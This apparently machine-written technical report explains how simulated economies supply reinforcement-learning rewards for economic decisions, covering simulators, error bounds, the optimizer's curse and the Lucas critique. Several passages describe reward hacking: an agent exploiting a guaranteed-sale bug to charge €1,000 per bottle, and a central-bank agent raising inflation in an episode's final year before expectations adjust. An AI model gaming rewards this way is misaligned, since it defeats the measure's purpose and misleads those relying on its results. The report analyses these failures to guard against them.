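# Simulated economies as a source of rewards for training economic judgment

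## How a simulated economy turns decisions into rewards

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number that scores the result, and changes so that actions with good scores become more likely. To train economic judgment this way, researchers use a simulated economy, which is a computer program that models a market, a firm or a national economy. The AI system sets prices, trades shares or chooses tax rates, and the program computes a score from the resulting profits, output or household welfare. A programmer can restart the simulation thousands of times from the same month to try different interest rates, which a central bank can't do in a real economy. But the score depends on the program's assumptions, so the system learns which decisions score well under those assumptions, and these may not work in a real economy.

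### The learning loop

The agent is the part of the system that makes decisions, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a shop's cash balance or last quarter's inflation, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, the number that training is meant to increase. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from observations. To avoid confusion, this report always calls a government's measures "economic policy". When the agent is a language model, the model itself is the policy, and it receives observations and produces actions as text. An episode is one run from start to end, and a reset returns the environment to a chosen starting state so that another policy can be run from there.

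Training aims at the total over an episode, since a good decision may cost something today. Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and colleagues (2024), in *ABIDES-Economist*, write the goal of each agent in their simulated economy as maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\beta^{t}R_t\right]$$

where *R* is the reward at step *t*, *H* the number of steps, and β a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Their steps are quarters of a year and β is 0.99, so a reward ten years away counts for about two-thirds of the same reward now.

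### Why economic decisions are hard to score

This scheme requires a way to grade the agent's actions, but no examples of the right ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models this way, gives the standard cases of checking a mathematical answer against the known result and running tests on a code patch. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds formal proofs, factual lookup and games. A program can pass weak tests and still be wrong, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that such rewards usually capture a narrow notion of quality. Still, these checks measure the desired result itself, or something close to it.

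Economic decisions have no known correct answers to score them against. Suppose a central bank raises its interest rate. The effects take months or years to arrive, a lag that Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) cite in *Economic World Model* when explaining why economies are harder for AI to learn than video or physics. In the meantime oil prices move, a bank fails, an election changes the tax code, and all of these affect the same inflation figure. A reward requires a comparison with the economy in which the central bank left the rate alone, but the episode happens only once, so nobody observes that economy. Records don't fill the gap either, since household surveys, for instance, seldom come with matching data on how firms and markets responded to the same event.

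A simulation supplies the missing comparison by construction. Its reward is verifiable in a narrow sense, because a program computes it and anyone can recompute it. Recomputing the reward does not check how it relates to any real economy.

### Three days in a shop

The following small example is based on the vending business in *EcoGym* (2026), a set of business simulations by the AI agent team of the phone maker OPPO. The numbers here are invented, and the demand rule is simpler than the one in *EcoGym*.

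A shop sells one kind of bottled drink. On the morning of day 1 it holds €200 in cash and 40 bottles that cost €1 each wholesale. The score is the shop's net worth, which counts cash, stock at wholesale cost, and goods paid for but not yet delivered, so it starts at €240. The agent sees these figures but not the demand rule, under which customers want 60 − 20*p* bottles a day at a price of *p* euros.

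The agent sets the price at €2 and orders 30 bottles for delivery on the morning of day 3. The program checks that the shop can pay and deducts €30 from its cash. It then calculates that customers will buy 20 bottles, removes those from the stock and adds €40 to the cash. In the evening the shop has €210, 20 bottles on the shelf and 30 on the way, so its net worth is €260. The day's reward is the change in net worth, +20.

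Now reset to the same morning and try something else. With the price held constant over three days, three policies come out as follows.

| Policy | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Final net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price €2.00, order 30 on day 1 | +20 | +20 | +20 | €300 |
| Price €2.00, no order | +20 | +20 | 0 | €280 |
| Price €1.50, order 30 on day 1 | +15 | +5 | +15 | €275 |

A real shopkeeper would experience only one of these rows and have to guess at the others. The table also shows the main technical difficulty of learning from such rewards. Both shops earn the same for two days, and the order raises earnings only on day 3, when the shop that didn't order has empty shelves. The learning algorithm has to attribute that later difference in earnings to the earlier decision to order.

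Two common algorithms assign credit to actions differently. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) starts several runs from the same state and compares their totals. Here the totals are 60, 40 and 35, the average is 45, and the runs receive +15, −5 and −10 before rescaling. Every action in a run gets the same credit, so the useful order gets no more than an irrelevant choice on day 2. If all the runs have the same total, they provide no learning signal. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward is still to come from any state. After training on enough episodes, the critic gives a higher estimate for a shop with stock on the way than for one without, so the order earns credit on the day the agent places it.

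### The same step in a whole economy

ABIDES-Economist, which Dwarakanath and colleagues built at J.P. Morgan, extends the loop to households, firms, a central bank and a government, each with its own observations and reward. Each step is one quarter. Households look at wages, prices, taxes and the interest rate, then choose how many hours to work at each firm and how much to buy. Firms turn the labor into goods and sell them. If customers ask for more than a firm has, the program divides the firm's stock among them in proportion to their requests. The firms then set next quarter's prices and wages, and the program updates households' savings and taxes. Finally, the central bank sets a new interest rate, and the government sets the tax rate and distributes credits.

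The rewards are formulas. A household gains from consumption and savings and loses from hours worked:

$$u=\frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}-\nu n^{2}+\mu\,\mathrm{sign}(m)\frac{|m|^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

with *c* for consumption, *n* for hours, *m* for savings, and γ, ν and μ for tastes that can differ between households. A firm's reward is its sales minus wages minus a charge for unsold stock. The central bank's is −(π − π\*)² + λ*y*², where π is inflation, π\* the target and *y* total output. The government's is a weighted sum of household utilities, with larger weights on households that have little saved or are in debt. Somebody had to choose every one of these terms. A designer who doubles λ gets a central bank that tolerates more inflation for the sake of output, and no data set settles what λ should be.

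The chosen terms affect what the agents learn. In one experiment with two households and two firms, Dwarakanath and colleagues trained all the agents in a calm economy and then gave the technology firm a burst of productivity. The firm cut its price and raised its wage, which helped it sell the goods it would otherwise have been charged for holding. The researchers say this matches intuition, and they describe the system as a framework for qualitative analysis, not accurate forecasting. That description is fair, because the direction of the response makes sense but the experiment doesn't test its size, which also affects the reward.

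### Five kinds of simulator

Simulators differ in how much their builders write by hand, how much they estimate from data, and which parts learn while the program runs.

ABIDES-Economist is an agent-based macroeconomic model. In such models, many separate households, firms and banks follow their own rules, and their interaction produces aggregates such as output or unemployment. The builder writes the accounting and market rules by hand and, in older models, the agents' behavior too. ABIDES-Economist takes its default parameters from earlier economic papers and its agents' options from US statistics. A household can work 0, 240, 480, 720 or 960 hours a quarter, and wages range from 7.25 to 56.87 dollars an hour. Any of the four types of agent can learn, while the rest follow fixed rules.

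*EconGym* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to EcoGym, is a larger toolkit of the same kind. It offers 11 types of role, including households that age and retire, monopolies, commercial banks and a pension authority. Users combine these roles into more than 25 tasks and choose which ones learn. The budget constraints, production functions and tax formulas come from theory. Birth and death rates come from data, as does household behavior, which a neural network copies from the 2022 US Survey of Consumer Finances.

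In one EconGym task, a pension authority sets the retirement age, contributions and payouts. A version trained by reinforcement learning kept the pension fund solvent for 165 simulated years, nearly 100 years longer than the actual US retirement age of 67 did. Learning went less smoothly when three authorities (tax, pensions and central bank) had to act together. The economy lasted 7 years when a language model controlled all three. When PPO controlled all three, it lasted 5 years in one configuration and 54 in another. A combination of a textbook tax formula, a learned pension authority and a language model as central bank lasted 78 years and had the highest output of the 33 configurations. Mi and colleagues concede in an appendix that EconGym's government interventions are not yet tuned to real-world responses, because few public data sets record both an intervention and how people reacted.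 The simulated households resemble Americans in 2022, but whether they would react like Americans to a new pension rule is untested, and the ranking of pension rules depends on those reactions.

Central banks more often use dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models. These are systems of equations for an economy whose households and firms optimize, form expectations consistent with the model, and face random shocks. Economists write the equations by hand and estimate many of the parameters from decades of quarterly data. Only the agent being trained learns, and it acts from outside the model by changing a setting such as the interest rate. *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal, 2026) gives a language model a common interface to six such models. The language model chooses a setting and how far to move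 it, within limits. The simulator then advances one period, and the reward rises as inflation, output and similar variables get closer to their targets. The interface can copy the full state of the economy, so several runs can start from the same quarter under identical conditions.

Before any training, Dubey and colleagues tried some moves by hand. In a simulated recession, a small cut in the interest rate raised the loss (the weighted squared distance from the targets) from 216 to 219, and a cut ten times as large raised it to 248. Cutting rates in a recession is ordinary practice, but its benefits come after the short window that the formula covered. An agent trained on that reward would learn to do nothing. A reward of this type can be bad even when the model's equations are good, because it also depends on the horizon and the weights.

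Order-book market simulators work on a scale of fractions of a second. An order book is an exchange's list of open offers to buy and sell, and a trade happens when a buy offer matches a sell offer. The best-known example, ABIDES, uses hand-written code to reproduce an exchange's messages, delays and matching rules. Traders in these simulators usually follow hand-written strategies too. When builders use data, they use it to set how often those traders arrive and what they do. An extension called ABIDES-Gym lets a single trader learn by trading in a market with these scripted traders.

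Business simulations, such as the vending shop in EcoGym, put the agent in charge of one company. Developers write the accounting rules and the form of the demand curve by hand. In EcoGym, only the manager adapts, while customers respond according to a formula. The parameters in these simulations are often based on little data. For example, EcoGym's product list comes from queries to an AI search engine, and language models generated the hidden seasonality and price sensitivity. A firm with good records could estimate such parameters more accurately, and some researchers have fitted a predictive model of company outcomes to data and used it to search for good decisions.

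Finally, in some simulations each household, trader or firm is a language model with a role, a memory and a list of permitted actions. The builder writes the roles and the market rules. The agents' behavior comes from the language model's training, mostly on text, so in a sense it is estimated from data, though not from data on the economic choices being simulated. The model's weights normally stay fixed during a run, and the agents adapt through their memories.

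A simulated economy can combine several modeling methods. *Economic World Model* by Mi, Ming and colleagues, for example, runs on EconGym and takes its structure from theory. A search adjusts the parameters until simulated output, consumption and debt follow the national accounts, and a neural network learns household behavior from survey data.

### The Economic World Models blueprint

In *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (August 2026), Han, Li and colleagues propose a single design that combines all this. They take the term "economic world model" from the economist Lin William Cong, one of their coauthors, and define such a system as a "generative engine for economic environments". One of its three uses is to train language models by reinforcement learning on pricing, trading, inventory, lending and planning, with rewards over both short and long horizons. They also propose that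 agents trained in the simulated economy then populate it, making it more realistic for training the next agents. They warn that agents and environment can adapt to each other until they are consistent inside the model but wrong about the world, so the design includes regular correction against outside data.

They grade existing systems on a ladder of six levels:

1. Agents follow fixed rules.
2. Agents adapt by reinforcement learning, evolutionary search or similar numerical methods.
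3. Agents are language models with beliefs and memory.
4. Agents acquire lasting new skills and strategies during the run.
5. The economy's rules and institutions change too.
6. The running simulation corrects itself as new real-world data arrive.

A literature search covering 1950 to April 2026 found 7,836 candidate papers. Language models screened them, and humans checked the doubtful cases. Of these papers, 737 qualified. Most are at levels 1 to 3, and almost none are at level 6. Those in the leading business and economics journals are almost all at levels 1 and 2.

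The ladder measures capability, and Han and colleagues say that a high level does not guarantee valid answers to what-if questions. A level 1 model that its builders fitted carefully before the run may give better rewards than a level 4 model with many inventive language models. But few simulators reach the top levels, so very few are corrected against the real world while they run, and anyone who wants to train on the others needs separate grounds for trusting them.

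### What makes a reward trustworthy

Training uses rewards to choose between policies, so the order in which rewards rank the policies matters more than the size of the rewards. A reward is trustworthy if it ranks policies as their real consequences would, even after a policy has been optimized against it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a similar standard for checkable tasks. The reward may be imperfect, but it must be reliable enough that optimizing it improves performance on the real task.

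A simulator can rank decisions correctly without copying the economy exactly. Suppose the shop's true demand is 60 − 20*p* and the simulator uses 45 − 15*p*. Every simulated sales figure is a quarter too low, but with enough stock on the shelf, €2.00 is still the best price and the other prices are still in the right order. Robotics researchers have measured similar cases by running the same policies in a simulator and on real machines. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points below the real ones, but the simulator ranked three policies correctly on both tasks.

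A simulation can match past sales and still give the agent the wrong rewards. Suppose the shop has always charged €2.00 and sold 20 bottles a day, and each bottle costs it €1.00. The rule 60 − 20*p* fits this history, but so does 36 − 8*p*, which describes customers who care less about price. Under the first rule, raising the price to €2.50 cuts daily profit from €20 to €15, so the agent should leave the price alone. Under the second, the same change increases profit to €24, so the agent should make it. The shop's history can't show which rule is right because it contains only one price. Mi, Ming and colleagues note that different economic mechanisms can produce similar outcomes. The problem is worse for whole economies because of the Lucas critique, which holds that behavior measured under one economic policy may change under another.

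Researchers can put a number on such errors. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), also from robotics, uses the mean maximum rank violation. With *R* for a policy's real score, *S* for its simulated score and *N* policies,

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\,|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the simulator reverses a pair and 0 otherwise, so each reversal is weighted by the real difference between the two options. If the shop's customers really follow 36 − 8*p* and the simulator uses 60 − 20*p*, the violation for the two prices is €4 a day. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) reports that simulated and real-robot tests ranked two policies in the same order in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the real success rates were 40% and 35%, while the simulated ones were 37.5% and 73.75%.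 Picking the wrong policy there would lower the real success rate by only five percentage points, although the simulated gap was 36.25 points.

The condition about optimization is the hardest to meet. Suppose the simulator's demand rule is correct between €1 and €3, but the programmer added a line guaranteeing that at least one bottle sells every day. The line changes nothing at ordinary prices, so the simulator passes every test on sensible policies. An agent that searches widely enough will find that a bottle priced at €1,000 brings in €999 of profit a day. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in a way that defeats its purpose. A ranking test on a handful of existing policies would have missed the flaw because none of them charged €1,000.

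## Theory of optimizing a policy in an inaccurate model

A simulator that guarantees a sale at any price has a gross programming error, but most simulator errors are smaller, such as a probability that is off by half a percentage point. Reinforcement learning theory shows how much these errors can distort a policy's total reward, and what happens when training selects policies by that total.

### The simulation lemma

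Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the basic result, the simulation lemma, in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. They studied an agent that builds a model of its environment while exploring it. If the model's probabilities and payoffs are close enough to the true ones, every policy has nearly the same value, meaning expected discounted total reward, in the model as in the environment.

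Later authors gave the lemma explicit constants. Lobel and Parr (2024) state that version in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and γ is the discount factor, so values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Let $e_R$ be the largest error in a step's expected reward. For the transition error $e_P$, take a state and an action, add up the absolute differences between the true and simulated probabilities of every next state (the L1 distance), and use the largest such sum. Then for every policy, with hats marking the simulator's quantities,

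$$|V-\hat V|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(e_R+\frac{\gamma e_P}{2(1-\gamma)}\right)$$

The proof is short. A policy's value is the reward of the current step plus the discounted value of the next state, so *V* = *R* + γ*PV*, where *P* holds the next-state probabilities under the policy. Subtracting the same equation for the simulator gives

$$V-\hat V=(R-\hat R)+\gamma(P-\hat P)V+\gamma\hat P(V-\hat V)$$

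The first term is at most $e_R$. In the second term, both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so adding a constant to all values doesn't change the term. We can therefore subtract the midpoint of the values' range, which leaves values of at most 1/(2(1−γ)) in size and limits the second term to $\gamma e_P/(2(1-\gamma))$. The third term is at most γ*D*, where *D* is the largest gap in any state. *D* is therefore at most the sum of the first two limits plus γ*D*, and solving for *D* gives the lemma.

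Suppose γ = 0.99, $e_R$ = 0 and $e_P$ = 0.01. The simulator then puts half a percent of the probability on the wrong next states, because the L1 distance counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is added. The bracket equals 0.495, and dividing by 1 − γ = 0.01 gives 49.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. If two policies were misjudged by that much in opposite directions, the simulator could rank them in the wrong order even if their true values were nearly 99 points apart.

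Errors in the reward formula do much less harm. An $e_R$ of 0.01 alone shifts the value by at most 1 point. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the transition error is multiplied by the square of the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), which is roughly the number of steps that count. With γ = 0.9, the same transition error shifts the value by at most 0.45 on a scale of 10, or 4.5% of the scale instead of 49.5%.

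The figure of 49.5 is too pessimistic, though. Lobel and Parr point out that the usual proof lets the simulator misplace new probability at every step, even after it has misplaced all there is. Their exact bound is

$$|V-\hat V|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-e_R}{1-\gamma(1-e_P/2)}$$

which gives 33.1 for the same numbers. A pair of shop policies can reach it. Policy A earns 1 a day forever, but the simulator wrongly gives the shop a 0.5% chance each day of closing for good. A's true value is 100 and its simulated value is 66.9. Policy B really does carry that risk, and the simulator leaves it out. The simulator then ranks B 33 points above A, when in reality A is 33 points better.

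An accurate enough simulator does lead to a good choice of policy. Lobel and Parr show that the policy that is best in the simulator falls short of the truly best one by at most twice the value error. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) adds that if the best candidate's true lead over the runner-up exceeds twice the error, that candidate will also rank first in the simulator. In the example, this requires a lead of 66 points.

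### Typical errors and the errors that training finds

Most policies do not suffer anything like the worst case. The lemma assumes the largest transition error at every step, whereas *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a version that averages the error over the states and actions the policy actually visits. It also matters where the misplaced probability goes. In lecture slides on reinforcement learning, Jamieson writes the lemma as an exact equation, which for state values and correct rewards reads

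$$V-\hat V=\gamma(I-\gamma\hat P)^{-1}(P-\hat P)V$$

The inverse matrix adds up discounted visits to each state, and the last factor is the error in the next state's value. If the simulator's extra 0.5% leads to a slow week worth 5 points less, instead of to permanent closure, each step contributes about 0.025 and the total error is about 2.5 points. The errors partly cancel if the simulator underestimates the next state's value in some states and overestimates it in others.

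Training favors policies with high simulated value, and a policy can score highly either because it is good or because the simulator overrates it. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, point out that developers usually fit simulators for average accuracy. A simulator can be right 99% of the time and still be wrong about one transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly.

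Their bounds contain a coverage constant κ, the largest ratio between how often a policy visits a situation and how often the data contain it. If the shop's records show a price above €3 on one day in a thousand, and the trained policy charges more than €3 every day, κ is at least 1,000. A low average error on the records then guarantees little about the model's accuracy at the prices the policy charges.

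Dann and colleagues also prove that the largest gap between simulated and real value is at most a constant times what an agent could collect if it were rewarded for the simulator's one-step error. This suggests training a second agent to look for errors, gathering real data where it goes, and refitting the simulator. In their control tasks, this reduced prediction error in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained purely in simulation came close to the best possible real performance. But the second agent has to act in the real environment, so a central bank using this method would have to try out interest rates chosen because its model predicts their effects badly.

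### The optimizer's curse

The policy that scores highest in a simulator tends to be overrated, even when the simulator is right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. Suppose 1,000 policies are equally good, and each score contains an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero. The highest of the 1,000 errors is on average 3.2 standard deviations above zero, so the winner's true value is expected to fall short of its score by that amount. With three policies, the expected shortfall is 0.85 standard deviations. The shortfall shrinks when the policies' true values are further apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed when they corrected an error in their original simulation results.

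Scoring every policy on 100 independent runs instead of one cuts the standard deviation of this kind of error to a tenth, so the winner is overrated by 0.32 of the original standard deviation. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian adjustment, which in the simplest case moves every score toward the average score. If true values have variance τ² and errors have variance σ², the adjustment keeps the fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of each score's distance from the average. If all policies are equally good, τ is zero and the adjustment removes the winner's lead.

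Running the simulator more times does not reduce a systematic error. If the simulator uses the wrong one of the two demand rules that fit the shop's sales history, it predicts a daily profit of €24 at a price of €2.50, when the shop would really earn €15. If daily sales also vary at random, averaging a million runs removes the random variation, but the average is still €24 because every run uses the same wrong demand rule.

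Selection also favors policies that the model systematically overrates. If the systematic errors of 1,000 equally good policies were independent and normal, the winner would again be overrated by 3.2 standard deviations, no matter how many runs each policy got. In practice, similar policies share errors, so there are fewer independent chances for a large overestimate, but a whole family of policies can be overrated together. The Bayesian adjustment could still help if the typical size of the systematic errors were known, but estimating that requires comparing simulated outcomes with real ones.

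### Hackable rewards

An overrated winner may still be the best policy available, so the size of the disappointment does not settle whether the ranking is right. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define the ranking problem formally in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let $J_1$ be a policy's expected total under the true reward and $J_2$ its total under a proxy, the reward that training uses instead. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains π and π′ with

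$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy is hackable if it reverses the true ranking of even one pair of policies. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because leaving out the kitchen can create ties but no reversals. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more.

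Their main theorem concerns rich sets of policies, which include some policy and every small change to its action probabilities. On such a set, a proxy that distinguishes between policies at all is either hackable or ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. The same problem arises among only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones. This is because a policy's total reward is the sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the reward for taking that action there. If two reward functions differ in more than scale and irrelevant constants, some small change in those frequencies raises one total and lowers the other, and a rich set includes a policy with that change.

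For a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist, except in some degenerate cases. This is a reason to worry less about a simulator that compares five written pension rules than about one that trains a pension authority from scratch. But any given simulator may still rank the five rules incorrectly.

The definition is also very strict. It counts even tiny reversals, and it counts reversals between policies that no training run would ever reach. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

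*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition closer to practice. It starts with a base policy, such as the way a shop sets its prices now, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy. The simulator with the guaranteed daily sale fits this definition if the shop's current prices vary within the ordinary range, where the simulated profits are exactly right.

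### Wrong dynamics instead of a wrong reward

Skalse and colleagues vary the reward and keep the environment fixed. Simulated economies often have the opposite fault, calculating profit correctly but mispredicting what customers will do. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), from the University of Edinburgh and Stanford, extends the theorem to this case. On a rich set of policies, a simulator that distinguishes between policies must either rank all of them correctly or reverse at least one pair. For finite lists of policies, the conditions that guarantee a useful unhackable reward do not guarantee a useful simulator free of reversals.

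The same work asks how large the reversals can get. It calls a simulator ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, reality favors one by more than ε and the simulator favors the other by more than ε. With δ for half of $e_P$, reversals of this size are impossible as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

$$H=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

For the simulator that misplaces half a percent of probability per step, and a tolerance of 1 point, *H* is about 15 steps, or less than four years if each step is a quarter of a year. Planning 100 steps ahead with the same tolerance would require a simulator that misplaces only about 0.01% per step, one-fiftieth of the original error. With the original error and 100 steps, the formula allows reversals of up to 33 points, and shop policies A and B produce a reversal of that size.

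### Refitting the simulator from the policy's own results

Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), mostly at Amazon, show in *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* why deploying a policy and updating the simulator with the results can fail to correct the simulator's errors. For example, a shop that places only small orders learns only what small orders earn. If large orders have become more profitable, its records don't show it, and a simulator that estimates each action separately keeps its old estimate for large orders.

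The loss from never switching to large orders can grow with the square of time. Suppose small orders start out €1 a day more profitable than large ones, and each day the shop places a small order, the daily profit from a large order rises by 10 cents. The two are equally profitable after 10 days. Switching once at the best moment would have earned about €200 more than never switching over 100 days, and about €900 more over 200 days. Refitting the demand model every night doesn't help unless the shop can infer the change from small orders alone, which is sometimes possible if the model has the right functional form. Otherwise, the shop has to try a large order.

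Parikh and colleagues tested several strategies on a simulated fleet of vending machines. When unsold stock was cheap, no strategy beat the original simulator's policy by more than a few percent. When unsold stock was expensive and demand had shifted at many machines, randomized trials on a sample of machines did best in most scenarios. They also prove that no strategy can improve on the simulator's policy if nothing has changed since calibration, so running trials means accepting some loss to find out whether anything has.

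### Applying the bounds to an economy

None of these results measures the error of an actual economic simulator. Most assume that the agent sees the full state of the environment. The basic lemma also assumes that the true transition probabilities are fixed, an assumption the Lucas critique calls into question. Economists can score a policy in several rival models, but the bounds don't show whether any of them is close to the truth.

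The main obstacle is that nobody knows $e_P$ for a national economy, and historical data can't be used to estimate it as precisely as long horizons require. For example, a simulator might leave out a type of crisis that has a 0.5% chance of starting in any quarter, or about once in fifty years. This error is the same size as the one in the shop example, though a crisis that ends would do less damage than permanent closure. There is a 30% chance that no such crisis occurs in sixty years of quarterly data, in which case leaving it out would not worsen the simulator's fit to the record.

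## The Lucas critique and simulators whose agents adapt

The simulation lemma takes transition probabilities as fixed. In a real economy, they depend on the decisions of households and firms, which depend on what people expect the government and the central bank to do. If a trained agent sets interest rates by a new rule, people who notice the rule will save, borrow and set prices differently.

### Lucas's argument

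In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued against using the large forecasting models of the time to compare economic policies. Economists had estimated the models' equations for consumption, investment, wages and prices mostly from postwar data. To compare policies, they put different taxes or spending into the same equations and compared the simulated results. This assumes that the equations stay the same whatever the government does. But a consumption equation summarizes how households decide how much to spend, and their best decision depends on the income and taxes they expect. A new policy gives them reason to change those expectations, so the equation changes too.

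Lucas writes the economy's next state as

$$y_{t+1}=F(y_t,x_t,\theta,\varepsilon_t)$$

where *x* stands for the government's measures, ε for random shocks and θ for the parameters of people's behavior. The usual practice kept θ fixed. Lucas replaces it with θ(λ), where λ describes the rule by which the government chooses *x*. When an AI system learns to make those choices, λ describes the policy in training, so the environment changes as the agent learns.

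His consumption example uses a household that spends its permanent income, which is the constant income worth as much as the varying income it expects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the household discounts the future by 5% a year and that, in the past, an extra €100 in one year has on average meant €40 more in every later year. An extra €100 then raises its permanent income by 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 40 = €43, and an economist studying its records will find that it spends €43 of every extra €100. If the government now announces a one-time rebate of €100, the household spends only €5 more that year. If the government announces €100 more every year, the household spends the full €100. The equation the economist estimated from the records predicts €43 in both cases.

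Lucas also analyzed a tax credit for buying machinery. The leading estimates assumed that firms regard such a credit as permanent, but a firm that expects it to end next year has a reason to buy now. In his example, the credit is typically absent for five years and then available for one. With a 14% cost of capital and 15% depreciation, switching it on raises the desired stock of machinery about 4.5 times as much as the standard method predicts. Lucas notes that the ratio would probably be smaller if firms needed more than a year to adjust.

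Lucas did not dispute that the models forecast well over a few quarters. Forecasters kept re-estimating their equations, which let them follow gradual changes in behavior without explaining them. Re-estimating doesn't help compare rules the government has never used, so a simulator's short-term forecasting record is weak evidence that its rewards are accurate. He also thought people's responses are predictable only when the government follows a rule they understand. A neural network that sets interest rates follows a fixed rule, but the public can't easily read that rule and would have to learn it from experience.

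### A ranking that reverses

Unexpected inflation can raise output for a while, because sellers mistake part of a general price rise for higher demand for their own product. Suppose that, in percent,

$$\text{unemployment}=5-0.5\,(\text{inflation}-\text{expected inflation})$$

and that a central bank's reward is −[(unemployment − 4)² + 0.1(inflation − 2)²]. People have come to expect inflation of 2%.

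| Inflation | Reward with expectations fixed at 2% | Reward once expectations catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3.43% | −0.29 | −1.20 |
| 4% | −0.40 | −1.40 |

In a simulator with fixed expectations, 4% inflation is better than 2% because it lowers unemployment from 5% to 4%. Once people expect 4% inflation, unemployment returns to 5% but inflation is still 4%, so 2% is better. An agent trained with fixed expectations would settle on 3.43%, which is best in the middle column but worse than 2% in the last column.

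Letting expectations adjust gradually helps only if episodes are long enough. If people close half the gap between actual and expected inflation each year, steady 4% inflation still earns more total reward than steady 2% in episodes of up to six years, and less in longer ones. Even in longer episodes, an agent can hold inflation at 2% and then raise it to 3.43% in the final year. Its reward for that year is −0.29 instead of −1, and the simulation stops before anyone's expectations change.

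The coefficient of 0.5 may not stay fixed either, because in Lucas's model it depends on the share of the variation in a seller's price that is specific to that seller's market. If that share is one half, the coefficient could be 0.5. If the central bank makes the general price level more erratic and the share falls to one fifth, the coefficient falls to 0.2, because sellers learn to treat most price rises as general inflation.

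### Agents with fixed rules

In many agent-based models, people's behavior is written into the program. *Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling* (Brusatin, Padoan and colleagues, 2024) starts from a typical macroeconomic model of this kind. A firm that sold everything and charges less than the market average raises its price by a random percentage up to a fixed maximum. A firm that has goods left over and charges at least the average cuts its price in the same way. Other firms adjust their output instead. Households set their shopping budgets according to income and bank deposits.

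Defenders of such models reply that Lucas criticized equations for whole economies, whereas these rules describe individuals. In an agent-based model, the relation between inflation and unemployment arises from the agents' interaction, so it can change under a new economic policy even if every agent keeps its rule. Researchers can also check individual rules against surveys and company records. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona, in *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models*, describe a field that increasingly uses such data. They classify models by whether the agents' starting values come from real microdata and whether the simulation tracks real time series.

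A model can do well on both counts and still have rules that people would abandon. The price rule above has a fixed maximum step, so a firm's price can't keep up if its costs rise faster, whereas real firms change prices more often when inflation is high. The shopping rule depends on income and deposits, so a tax cut has the same immediate effect whether the government announces it as temporary or permanent, which is the error in Lucas's consumption example. A fixed rule is credible under a new economic policy if people would have no reason to change it or no means of doing so. For example, a household without savings or credit can't spend a tax cut before it arrives, and shoppers probably won't visit more stores because the central bank raises its rate by half a point.

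The same question applies to behavior that a neural network copies from survey data. In *Economic World Model*, Mi and colleagues tested one response to policy, the short-run effect of government borrowing on consumption, and their simulator reproduced the effect found in a standard life-cycle model. This test is more relevant than a match with past consumption, but it compares the simulator with another model rather than with households that lived through a change in borrowing.

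### Optimizing agents with consistent expectations

DSGE models became the main response to the Lucas critique. Their households and firms have rational expectations, meaning that they expect what the model implies. Nobel laureate Thomas Sargent helped develop rational expectations, and NTU Singapore's *Rational Expectations, World Models, and the Future of AI* (2026) reports a lecture in which he called them a technical device for building models, not a claim about psychology. People's beliefs affect how the economy behaves, and the economist looks for beliefs that the resulting behavior confirms. In the inflation example, households that know the central bank will always choose 4% expect 4%, so the simulator returns −1.4 from the first year.

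The case that these models escape the critique depends on separating parameters that change with the government's rule from those that don't. Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, explicitly assumes that "deep" parameters such as preferences and technology stay the same when the rule changes, so economists can solve the model again under the new rule to predict how people will behave. More data from the old rule can't replace this step, because decisions such as saving depend on expectations about the whole future rule.

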